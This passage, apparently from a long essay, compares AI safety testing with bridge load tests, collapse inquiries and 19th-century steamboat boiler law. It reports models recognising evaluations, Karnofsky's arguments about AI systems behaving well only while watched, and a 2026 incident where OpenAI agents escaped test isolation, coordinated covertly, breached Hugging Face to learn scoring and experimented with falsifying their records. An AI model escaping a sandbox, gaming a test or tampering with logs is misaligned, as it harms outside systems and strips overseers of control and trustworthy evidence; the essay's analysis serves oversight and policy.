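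The trials also have to be independent and representative. If a developer runs 1,000 questions 100 times each, the result is strong evidence about those 1,000 questions but much weaker evidence about others. Or suppose the test leaves out a type of request that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and the model fails on a tenth of those requests. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, more than 30 times the limit that the developer calculated. That limit was correct for the requests in the test, but it does not apply to real use because of distribution shift.

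Jones and colleagues make better forecasts than simple counting does because they measure how close each query comes to producing a failure, much as engineers measure how far a structure sags under load. But like simple counts, their forecasts become less reliable when the queries in deployment differ from those in the test.

### Does the test resemble real use?

A load test is informative only if the test load resembles the real one, the structure stays the same afterwards, and the structure doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it.

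Engineers work hard to make a test load resemble the real one. At the football stadium, they could not load every row of seats, so they calculated an arrangement of drums that would produce the same internal forces in selected rows as loading every row. The Transportation Research Board warns against stacking loose weights on bridges, partly because the weights can form an arch as the deck sags and carry some of the load to the supports. Engineers can spot these problems because they know what the test has to reproduce, such as the bending at midspan.

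AI testers don't know which features of a request matter, and changes that look trivial can alter the result. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for models, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. In a separate experiment, models showed signs of having memorised 72.5 per cent of the questions. Unlike concrete, which doesn't get stronger when an engineer publishes the test load, a model can score higher on a test whose questions were in its training data.

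A single good answer is also weak evidence that a model will answer well every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question.

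Arithmetic alone accounts for much of that drop, because a model with an independent 97 per cent chance on each question gets four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who uses the model more than once. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam doesn't give a failure rate for everyday use. But it does show that a single-try score reveals little about a model's weakest performance, which is what a structural engineer would want to know about.

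### Does the system stay the same?

The Transportation Research Board expects a bridge's reliability index, β, to rise after a successful load test and then to decline over the years as the bridge corrodes, repeated loading cracks its steel, and trucks get heavier.

AI models have an advantage over physical structures because their parameters don't corrode and every copy of a model is identical, so a test of one copy is a test of all of them. But any flaw is also in every copy. The bigger problem is that developers keep retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to new tools and giving it longer tasks with less supervision. Each change can make earlier results obsolete. Running the evaluations again is much easier than closing a bridge to test it, though, so developers can largely solve this problem if they are willing to take the time.

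### Does the model respond to being tested?

Unlike a floor under a load test, software can detect that it is being tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model was shown 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each transcript looked like a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation,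 so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, but Anthropic has since replaced it with more capable models, so the best current models can probably do better.

The exact scores depend on the method. When the researchers used questions that an earlier study had chosen for a single model, some other models scored up to 0.08 lower. The identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript also accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. These effects are as large as many of the differences between models, so the ranking is less certain than the general finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that finding with a different method. In all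 six models it studied, a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers distinguished evaluation prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly and regard the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That is reasonable only if the models answered honestly. A model could hide its awareness by claiming not to see the difference, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested for this.

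A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then acts differently, and there is some evidence that models do. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, and this changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

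Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of models recognising tests. If a model recognises every test, 100,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Current models recognise tests imperfectly, so evaluations still provide some evidence, but nobody knows how much to discount it.

### Karnofsky's four reasons

Holden Karnofsky would like AI safety research to work like car safety research. Carmakers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and a fault that the tests miss causes a few accidents and then a recall. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he gives four reasons why good test results could be misleading for AI.

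Karnofsky names one problem with testing AI safety after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while winning the Tour de France seven times, until investigators uncovered a sophisticated doping programme. If a new training method makes an AI system's visible deceptions rarer, the system may have become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when it will be caught. Karnofsky thinks the third outcome could be useful if developers audited real use so often that the system usually expected to be caught.

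An AI system might behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down, then behave differently once it can stop them. Similarly, two of King Lear's daughters flattered him while he was choosing who would get his kingdom, and turned on him once he had given it to them. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests partly by testing cars on the road. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system, because it would have to give the system a real opportunity to take control.

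The other two reasons concern systems that don't exist yet. Karnofsky compared studying the AI of 2022 to studying human medicine using only mice, because AI systems were then too weak to manipulate their supervisors in the ways that worried him. If AI systems become far more capable than people, preparing for them may be like preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

The lab mice problem, that models may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers want to study, has become smaller since 2022. Researchers can now study models that recognise evaluations, and Kutasov and colleagues could experiment on models that sometimes chose blackmail. But a model capable enough to be worth studying may also notice that it is being studied. This progress has therefore worsened the Lance Armstrong problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is safe or only behaves well during tests.

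Lear's problem is harder for any testing programme to solve. Developers can give a system more authority in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, as engineers do when they load a bridge with trucks. This works if trouble shows up early, as it probably would with a clumsy system that misbehaves whenever it sees a chance. But a system that waited until it was sure its misbehaviour would succeed would pass every step before the last, like high-strength concrete that shows almost no damage until it breaks. Karnofsky's argument shows only that a series of successful steps couldn't rule out this behaviour, not that AI systems will behave this way.

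The first-contact problem is a problem of extrapolation, and the engineers Byrnes describes could extrapolate only because they had a good theory. Without such a theory, results from today's models are weak evidence about far more capable systems.

### Why trials are enough for many drugs

An obvious reply is that medicine works without a full theory. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing in detail how they work, and regulators approve drugs mainly on trial results. Karnofsky himself cites medicine as a field where testing works. Researchers try a drug on cells, then animals, then people, and each stage is a reasonable guide to the next.

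Drug trials can establish safety without an understanding of the mechanism, as the reply says, but they also come close to meeting the conditions for a valid load test. The pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial, and the volunteers resemble the patients who will take it. People do respond to being in a trial, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill and don't tell the volunteers or their doctors who got which. The molecule can't detect that it is being tested, but an AI model may, so developers would have to prevent the model from detecting the evaluation. The scores on EvalDetectBench show how hard that is.

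Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed deleting the last reply in a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages, the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

Drug trials also leave rare harms undetected. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Regulators can tolerate this because doctors continue to report harm after approval, and regulators can withdraw a drug that proves dangerous. One patient's reaction also doesn't make the next patient's worse. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence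 & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Trials could replace theory for the airline's booking agent. The airline could give the agent a random sample of real requests and have an employee check every refund before any money goes out. Because the requests would be real, the agent would have no artificial test to recognise. Mistakes would be easy to see and cheap to correct, and a large airline could collect 100,000 checked cases in a reasonable time. It would have to repeat the trial for each new version of the agent, just as a drug company has to test each new molecule. Building law also allows tests to replace theory. Chicago's rule on *Preconstruction load tests*, like Ohio's, requires a test where accepted engineering practice can't produce a design.

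Trials can't replace theory when the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure in trials, when testers can't reproduce the conditions that matter, or when the first failure would be a catastrophe. All three conditions apply to an AI system that runs critical infrastructure and could disable its own monitoring. Structural engineers face some of the same limits. They can't test a dam against a thousand-year flood, but they can calculate what the flood would do to it.

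## Learning from collapses and learning from AI incidents

When a structure fails in a way nobody had calculated or tested for, engineers can still learn from the wreckage. A collapse changes a code only if someone secures the evidence, an independent body finds and publishes the cause, a committee revises the relevant clause, and governments adopt the revision. In his history for NIST, Ellingwood writes that structural engineering seems to have progressed by learning from its mistakes more than most kinds of engineering have. He adds that this learning usually happens in public, to the discomfort of many engineers.

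### From a wrecked hospital to a new formula

On 9 February 1971, an earthquake in San Fernando, California, wrecked Olive View, a nearly new public hospital. The psychiatric unit collapsed, and the main building was left leaning on broken columns. Engineers from the National Bureau of Standards helped investigate the damage.

Most of the main building's ground-floor columns had steel wound around the core in a tight spiral, which held the concrete together even after the outer layer broke off. A few corner columns had separate hoops spaced further apart, and these shattered. By comparing the two, engineers learned which detail to require in future.

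They also had to ask why the code let designers plan a hospital for no more force than an office building. The Uniform Building Code, the model code then used in the western states, gave the sideways earthquake force in its 1973 edition as

V = ZKCW

Here W is the building's weight, and the other terms stand for the region's earthquake hazard (Z), the type of frame (K) and how quickly the building sways (C). In the 1976 edition the formula became

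V = ZIKCSW

The factor S raises the design force on unfavourable soil. The importance factor, I, is 1.5 for hospitals and fire stations, so designers had to plan them for 50 per cent more force than an ordinary building. California had meanwhile passed a law moving the review of hospital plans from local building departments to the state.

In 1994 the Northridge earthquake shook the hospital that had replaced Olive View on the same site. Its structure was almost undamaged, but broken pipes flooded the building and staff had to evacuate the patients. The new rules had kept the building standing, but engineers still had to work out how to keep a hospital open after an earthquake.

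San Fernando was unusually easy to learn from because the earthquake tested many buildings at once and nobody could blame one designer for all the damage. It was harder to learn from the Hartford Civic Center, whose roof fell in January 1978, a few hours after several thousand people had left a basketball game. Consultants for different parties disagreed about which part gave way first, and no court decided between them because the lawsuits were settled about six years later. The National Bureau of Standards investigated the snow and rain loads before the collapse, which it could do without deciding whose design was at fault. This was one of the inquiries behind the 1982 load standard. Ellingwood thinks the effort to write that standard succeeded partly because engineers saw the bureau as representing the whole profession rather than one interest group.

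### Inquiries, surveys and confidential reports

Since 2002, a federal law has allowed NIST to send a team to investigate a major building failure. The team can enter the site, take evidence and compel testimony, and nobody may use its report in a suit for damages. NIST can only recommend changes, which the code committees may reject, but they have acted on some. After NIST investigated the World Trade Center collapse, the 2009 International Building Code required an extra exit stairway in most buildings taller than 420 feet. These investigations are rare and take years. NIST opened one in 2021, after part of a condominium tower in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people.

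Most failures are too small for a federal team to investigate, and engineers have good reasons not to discuss them. An engineer who describes a mistake may lose clients or give a plaintiff evidence, and a settlement often requires both sides to keep quiet about the failure.

Britain has had a partial remedy since 2005, a confidential reporting scheme now called Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS). It grew out of a committee that engineers set up in 1976 after, according to International Fire and Safety Journal, failures of box girder bridges and the collapse at Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of the building. STRUCTURE magazine's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety* describes the scheme as a copy of one that NASA developed for aviation. Anyone who works with structures can report a concern, a near miss or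 a failure. Staff remove identifying details, and a panel of experienced engineers checks the report and draws out the lesson. An American branch started in 2019 and adds a legal review before publication (ASCE, 2021).

*The Formation, Development, and Future of CROSS* (2022) describes the scheme's aim as finding the precursors of failures, which are often visible only to people on the site. ENR's *CROSS-US Calls for Input on Keeping Structures Safe During Pauses* says that the British scheme had published more than 900 reports, and quotes its founder, Alastair Soane, as saying that the difference between a near miss and a catastrophe "can be wafer thin". The total has since passed 1,000 reports and alerts over two decades, about 50 a year. That is very few for all the structures in a country, so most near misses probably go unreported. Because reporting is voluntary, the numbers also can't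 show whether any kind of failure is becoming more common.

Published surveys cover more failures, but many explain them only as "human error", as Ren and colleagues complained. A detailed account of one failure is often more useful. An essay in STRUCTURE magazine lists what went wrong at the Quebec Bridge, which fell during construction in 1907 and killed 75 people. The designers set the allowable stresses too high and assumed a dead load about 18 per cent too low, and they never corrected that figure. Nobody seriously reviewed the design. Steel members bent visibly for more than two months before the collapse, but the engineers explained the bending away and ignored the labourers who raised concerns.

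### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The nearest AI equivalent of a collapse inquiry followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main attack ended, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

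OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also had the messages the agents exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

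They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. This corrected the public account of the motive. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer to any task, but they believed that the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

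The correction matters because different causes need different remedies. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have hidden them better, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues more generally that a harmful action doesn't by itself reveal why a model took it. A simple filter may stop an innocent mistake, but a model that intends to get around its developer will get around the filter too.

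The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions. It barred them from examining how training had produced this behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI's own report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that complex cheating had become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. This explanation is plausible and detailed, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

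In July, METR proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In August, its own staff could interview researchers and read nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model or search its training data. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the attack, so the investigators couldn't test whether it would do the same again under the same conditions. After a steel structure collapses, by contrast, investigators can cut samples from the broken members and test them in a laboratory.

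Unlike the rubble of a collapsed building, the evidence could have been altered by the agents under investigation. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they had made one command look like another. The examples the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments. But OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to some of its systems, so the investigators could not completely rule out tampering.

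The investigators also had too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short fragments of text), so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

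Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to calling it independent because OpenAI could remove any non-public information and could decline to invite the investigators again. One asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Wijk and colleagues admit that they wanted companies to stay willing to invite outsiders, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited them back to see more data. The corrected motive shows that even this limited inquiry was worth having, but the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's word about the causes in training and the quality of the remedies.

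Members of Congress have tried to get more information. Representative Casar told OpenAI that its first reply was insufficient because the company had not released the logs he requested. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of all similar incidents and asked whether the company had restricted what the investigators could see. Both were requests, whereas NIST has the power to enter a site and take the evidence.

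### Which rule changed

OpenAI had received a warning before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the managers in charge of the response did not yet understand what the message board meant. By the next day, agents had regained access to the internet.

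The new procedure reverses the decision of 27 June. When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a counterpart to a revised clause in an engineering code, because it changes what people must do when they are unsure. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company expects its new controls to add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of parts of training.

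Later testing showed that the remedy was incomplete. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks in the autumn attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's willingness to let them try is a good sign, since after a structural failure, a revised clause in a building code may not be tested until another earthquake.

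The remaining step, adoption, is where the resemblance to a building code ends. The 1976 earthquake formula bound every designer in any city that adopted it, whereas OpenAI's procedure binds only OpenAI, which can change it at any time. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI’s rogue AI incident* describes two bills that lawmakers proposed in response, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and one to require security audits by accredited auditors. Neither bill would turn the lesson of one failure into a rule for everyone's next design, as a code committee does.

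A lesson is also hard to write into a rule if nobody compares the failure with the existing rules. *V&V takes on OpenAI’s long-horizon incidents* examines another case where an OpenAI model took an irreversible action outside the company. (V&V, or verification and validation, means checking a system against its requirements.) Two provisions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already covered the situation, but the public account of the incident didn't mention them. An engineer in a safety-critical industry would have asked why the tests had not caught a breach of a known requirement.

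### What makes a record of failures usable

A single inquiry can correct a mistake, but engineers need many cases described in the same terms to learn which mistakes are common. Structural engineers have a workable vocabulary for this, with terms such as buckling, overload and missing reinforcement, although even they confuse calculated failures with actual collapses. AI incident records are less orderly. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, and the OECD's incident monitor uses AI to help sort news coverage. One OECD entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a count of entries would treat two companies' failures as one.

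Such databases can show what kinds of things go wrong, but they seldom contain evidence of why. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* warns that the evidence was often never captured, or remains inside one company. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a better record. It divides causes into those in the system (such as dangerous training data), those in its surroundings (such as malicious instructions hidden in an email) and errors of understanding (such as misreading a request). Developers would have to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Companies could start doing this now, without a new theory of how models work.

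A failure rate also requires a count of everything that could have failed. Proske and Schmid could estimate 3.3 collapses per million buildings because they had a rough count of the world's buildings. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Whether that is alarming or reassuring depends on how many millions of tasks the agents had done, a number the developers could supply.

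A failure rate may mislead even when the number of agents is known. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and the 1,200 that used the message board were between 1 and 6 per cent of them. But these were not 1,200 separate failures, because agents found one another's messages, shared methods and assigned one another work. A building collapse in one city doesn't cause collapses in the next, so engineers can treat most collapses as independent events. It is unclear whether to count the July incident as one failure or 700.

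AI comes closer to meeting the precondition that causes of failure recur. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents setting up similar message boards. Other developers can look for the combination of an impossible task, a strong incentive to succeed and a way out of the test environment. Anthropic's discovery also illustrates the purpose of disclosure, since it followed another company's account of the same kind of problem.

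The hardest condition to meet is that the technology changes slowly enough for the lesson to remain useful. Ellingwood made this point about safety factors based on judgement, and it applies equally to failure records. Engineers could use the lesson of Olive View's columns for decades because reinforced concrete stayed much the same. By the time OpenAI published its reports in August, it was preparing a more capable model, Astra, and rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, a single International Building Code cycle earlier.

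Findings about one model's behavior may not apply to the next. Advice to remove impossible tasks from a test, or to stop when an alarm is unexplained, should still apply because it concerns the people and the test environment. A first AI code could reasonably start with rules of this kind.

### What the law requires companies to report

Governments have begun to require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner in the worst cases. They must also investigate,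 and must not alter the system in ways that could spoil the evidence until they have informed the authorities.

These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. California's definition includes loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt in the July incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the July incident qualifies, and the case for the 27 June alert would be even weaker. The European article is aimed at systems on the market, so it would usually exclude an unreleased research model.

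It is too early to judge how well the duties work. California's first annual summary of the reports it has received isn't due until January 2027, the same month New York's law is due to take effect. California will publish only anonymous, combined information, which protects companies but may leave out details other developers need to avoid the same mistake.

A scheme like CROSS could collect what these laws don't cover, though anonymity would be harder to provide. Britain has so many structures that an engineer can describe a cracked beam without revealing whose it is. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a detailed account of an unusual incident might identify the company. An AI scheme would probably need the companies' agreement in advance, or legal protection like the rule that keeps NIST's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

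### Failures that leave no second chance

Engineers can revise a code after a collapse only if most of society survives it. Society survived the collapses at San Fernando and Hartford, and it has survived every AI incident so far. If an AI system permanently took control from people, nobody could hold an inquiry and fix the next version, so developers have to learn about failures like that from smaller ones.

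Suppose that one near miss in 100 turns into a catastrophe. (The figure is invented.) A developer that ignores near misses can expect a catastrophe after about 100 of them. If it finds and removes the cause after the tenth, the chance that the catastrophe has already happened is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

So near-miss reporting can prevent most catastrophes of this kind, though not all, but only if someone acts on the reports, and the sooner the better. At the Quebec Bridge and at OpenAI, people close to the work noticed the warning signs weeks before the failure, and those in charge either explained them away or did not understand them. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee's remark, first published by Time, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". An outside panel like the one at CROSS would be less used to such incidents and might have taken them more seriously.

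The calculation also assumes that the odds stay at one in 100. They could get worse as models become more capable, because a system that is better at attacking other computers can do more damage if it reaches the internet. Without reliable records, a fall in reported near misses could mean either that models had become safer or that they had become better at hiding misbehaviour. Investigators could reconstruct the July incident because the agents, which were trying to fool scoring software, left a long record and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. METR argued in October that, as AI systems begin to cover up misbehaviour, developers should protect the tools that record the systems' actions as carefully as any critical security system.

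## Inspection and the power to refuse, from steamboat boilers to AI models

Investigators arrive after a failure, but an inspector who can refuse approval may prevent one if there is something to check the work against. AI lacks a theory that predicts what a model will do, though the history of steamboat boilers suggests that inspection rules can work without a complete theory. The US Congress regulated boilers before anyone fully understood why they exploded, and it succeeded with its second law after the first failed.

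### Boilers that nobody understood

James Watt ran his steam engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he expected boiler explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built more powerful and economical high-pressure engines, which steamboat owners bought. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The patent commissioner estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

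Engineers added safety valves, which release steam when the pressure gets too high, and lead plugs, which were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson's explanation is that engineers did not know what went on inside a boiler and had assumed operators would be careful, but crews had little training and could get more work out of an engine by disabling its safety devices.

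In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study why boilers explode. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The institute disproved the common belief that water in a boiler breaks down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler can burst without any sudden rise in pressure. In the experiments, pumping water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to a popular theory that the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler.

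The institute published the report in its own journal but printed only 500 other copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews had noticed that boilers exploded when the water in them was low, but could not explain why. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept boiling the water away. The falling water left metal exposed to the fire, and the metal weakened as it heated.

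### 1838: an opinion for five dollars

Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws achieved almost nothing because they applied only to travel within each state. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat an early federal bill. He said he had never been in a steamboat accident and always asked when he boarded whether the machinery was in good order.

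In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. In July Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers, the first federal safety regulation. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, who had to be "skilled and competent" and could have no interest in manufacturing steam engines. The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection and received a certificate giving his opinion on whether the boilers were sound.

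The act did not specify a maximum pressure, a thickness for the iron or a test. Langlois and colleagues consider even an honest visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test. Many inspections were also careless or fraudulent. Judges struggled to find inspectors because most people who understood steamboats had a financial interest in building them.

The act required the owner to obtain a certificate and give it to the customs officer who issued the boat's licence. It also did not specify what should happen if the inspector's opinion was unfavourable, and it did not stop the owner from asking a second inspector.

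Congress relied instead on punishment after the fact. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

One of the act's few technical rules may even have done harm. It required captains to open the safety valve when a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. This also let water escape as steam when, on most boats, the pump had stopped replacing it.

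### 1852: numbers, a test and a written refusal

On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers aboard and only two lifeboats. At least 70 people died. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* also reports seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress acted. The death toll may include other accidents, because data from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers for all of 1852.

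The U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days after the fire. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with this one. Mechanics supplied the comparison. In a thin cylinder, the pull on the metal is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness:

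110 × 42 ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 pounds per square inch

A 48-inch boiler of the same iron reaches that stress at 96 pounds of pressure, so 96 would be its limit. Good wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch, which suggests a safety factor of about five, though the riveted seams were weaker than the plates.

Once a year the inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to a proof load of one and a half times the working limit, or 165 pounds for the standard boiler. Because water barely compresses, a boiler that fails the test usually leaks instead of exploding. The test could not show whether a crew would let the water run low, so the act also required a supply of feed water whether or not the boat was moving, metal plugs that melted just above the working pressure, and gauges for water and steam. Anyone who deliberately blocked a safety valve faced a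 $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison.

The inspectors could now refuse to approve a passenger steamer, and without their approval the customs officer could not license it. They had to put their reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector. Until the owner fixed the fault or won the appeal, no other board could inspect the boat. Customs officers also had to send one another the names of refused boats, so an owner could not get around a refusal by going to another port.

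Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the government. Inspectors drew fixed salaries, from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York. An inspection by anyone with a personal interest in the boat was void.

Engineers and pilots now needed licences, which inspectors renewed each year and could revoke for negligence. Under the act, if the engineer on a river steamer judged it unsafe to continue because of damaged machinery, the captain was supposed to stop. The captain could overrule the engineer, but then he and the owners were liable for all resulting injuries to passengers, however careful they had been. Congress later worried about engineers' refusals too, and *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives*, of 1866, includes a provision on licensed engineers and pilots who "wrongfully or unreasonably refuse to serve".

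Congress recognized that it had more to learn about boilers, so it ordered the supervising inspectors to collect statements from experienced people on the causes of explosions. The Treasury had to report the results and propose further laws. Under the act, the Treasury also introduced a disputed device, Evans's patent safety guard, which Bernhardt (2008) studies in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* as a failure of "scientific technology".

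### Whether the second law worked

The rates and distances that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers imply 103 explosions in the eight years up to 1852 and 47 in the next eight. People travelled over 70 per cent further in the second period, so explosions per mile fell by nearly three quarters.

The law explains only part of the improvement, because explosions per mile had already fallen by about four fifths between the late 1820s and around 1850. Builders had learned to make better boilers, and shortly before 1852 many owners had installed a separate pump that worked while the boat was stopped.

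Langlois and colleagues therefore projected the earlier trend forward. Their model predicts about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 without the law, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap shrinks from 17 explosions in 1853 (22 predicted, 5 actual) to 4 in 1860 (10 predicted, 6 actual), so the law may mainly have hastened improvements that were already coming. The 1838 act had no measurable effect.

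They also suggest that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, but their own results give this little support. In 1849 the patent commissioner spread the Franklin Institute's findings much more widely by distributing 10,000 copies of a new report. The researchers found no significant break in the trend at 1850, but they did find one at 1852. The research probably helped Congress write a better law, but that doesn't show that it saved lives on its own.

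The inspectors remained subject to politics despite their good results. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a correspondent praised the law but complained that the new administration had already removed some of the most deserving supervising inspectors. By 1860 boilers were no longer the main danger. Scientific American counted 474 steamboat deaths that year. Explosions caused 80, with 45 more in a late accident, while a single collision on Lake Michigan killed 300.

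### 1871: rules that experts could change

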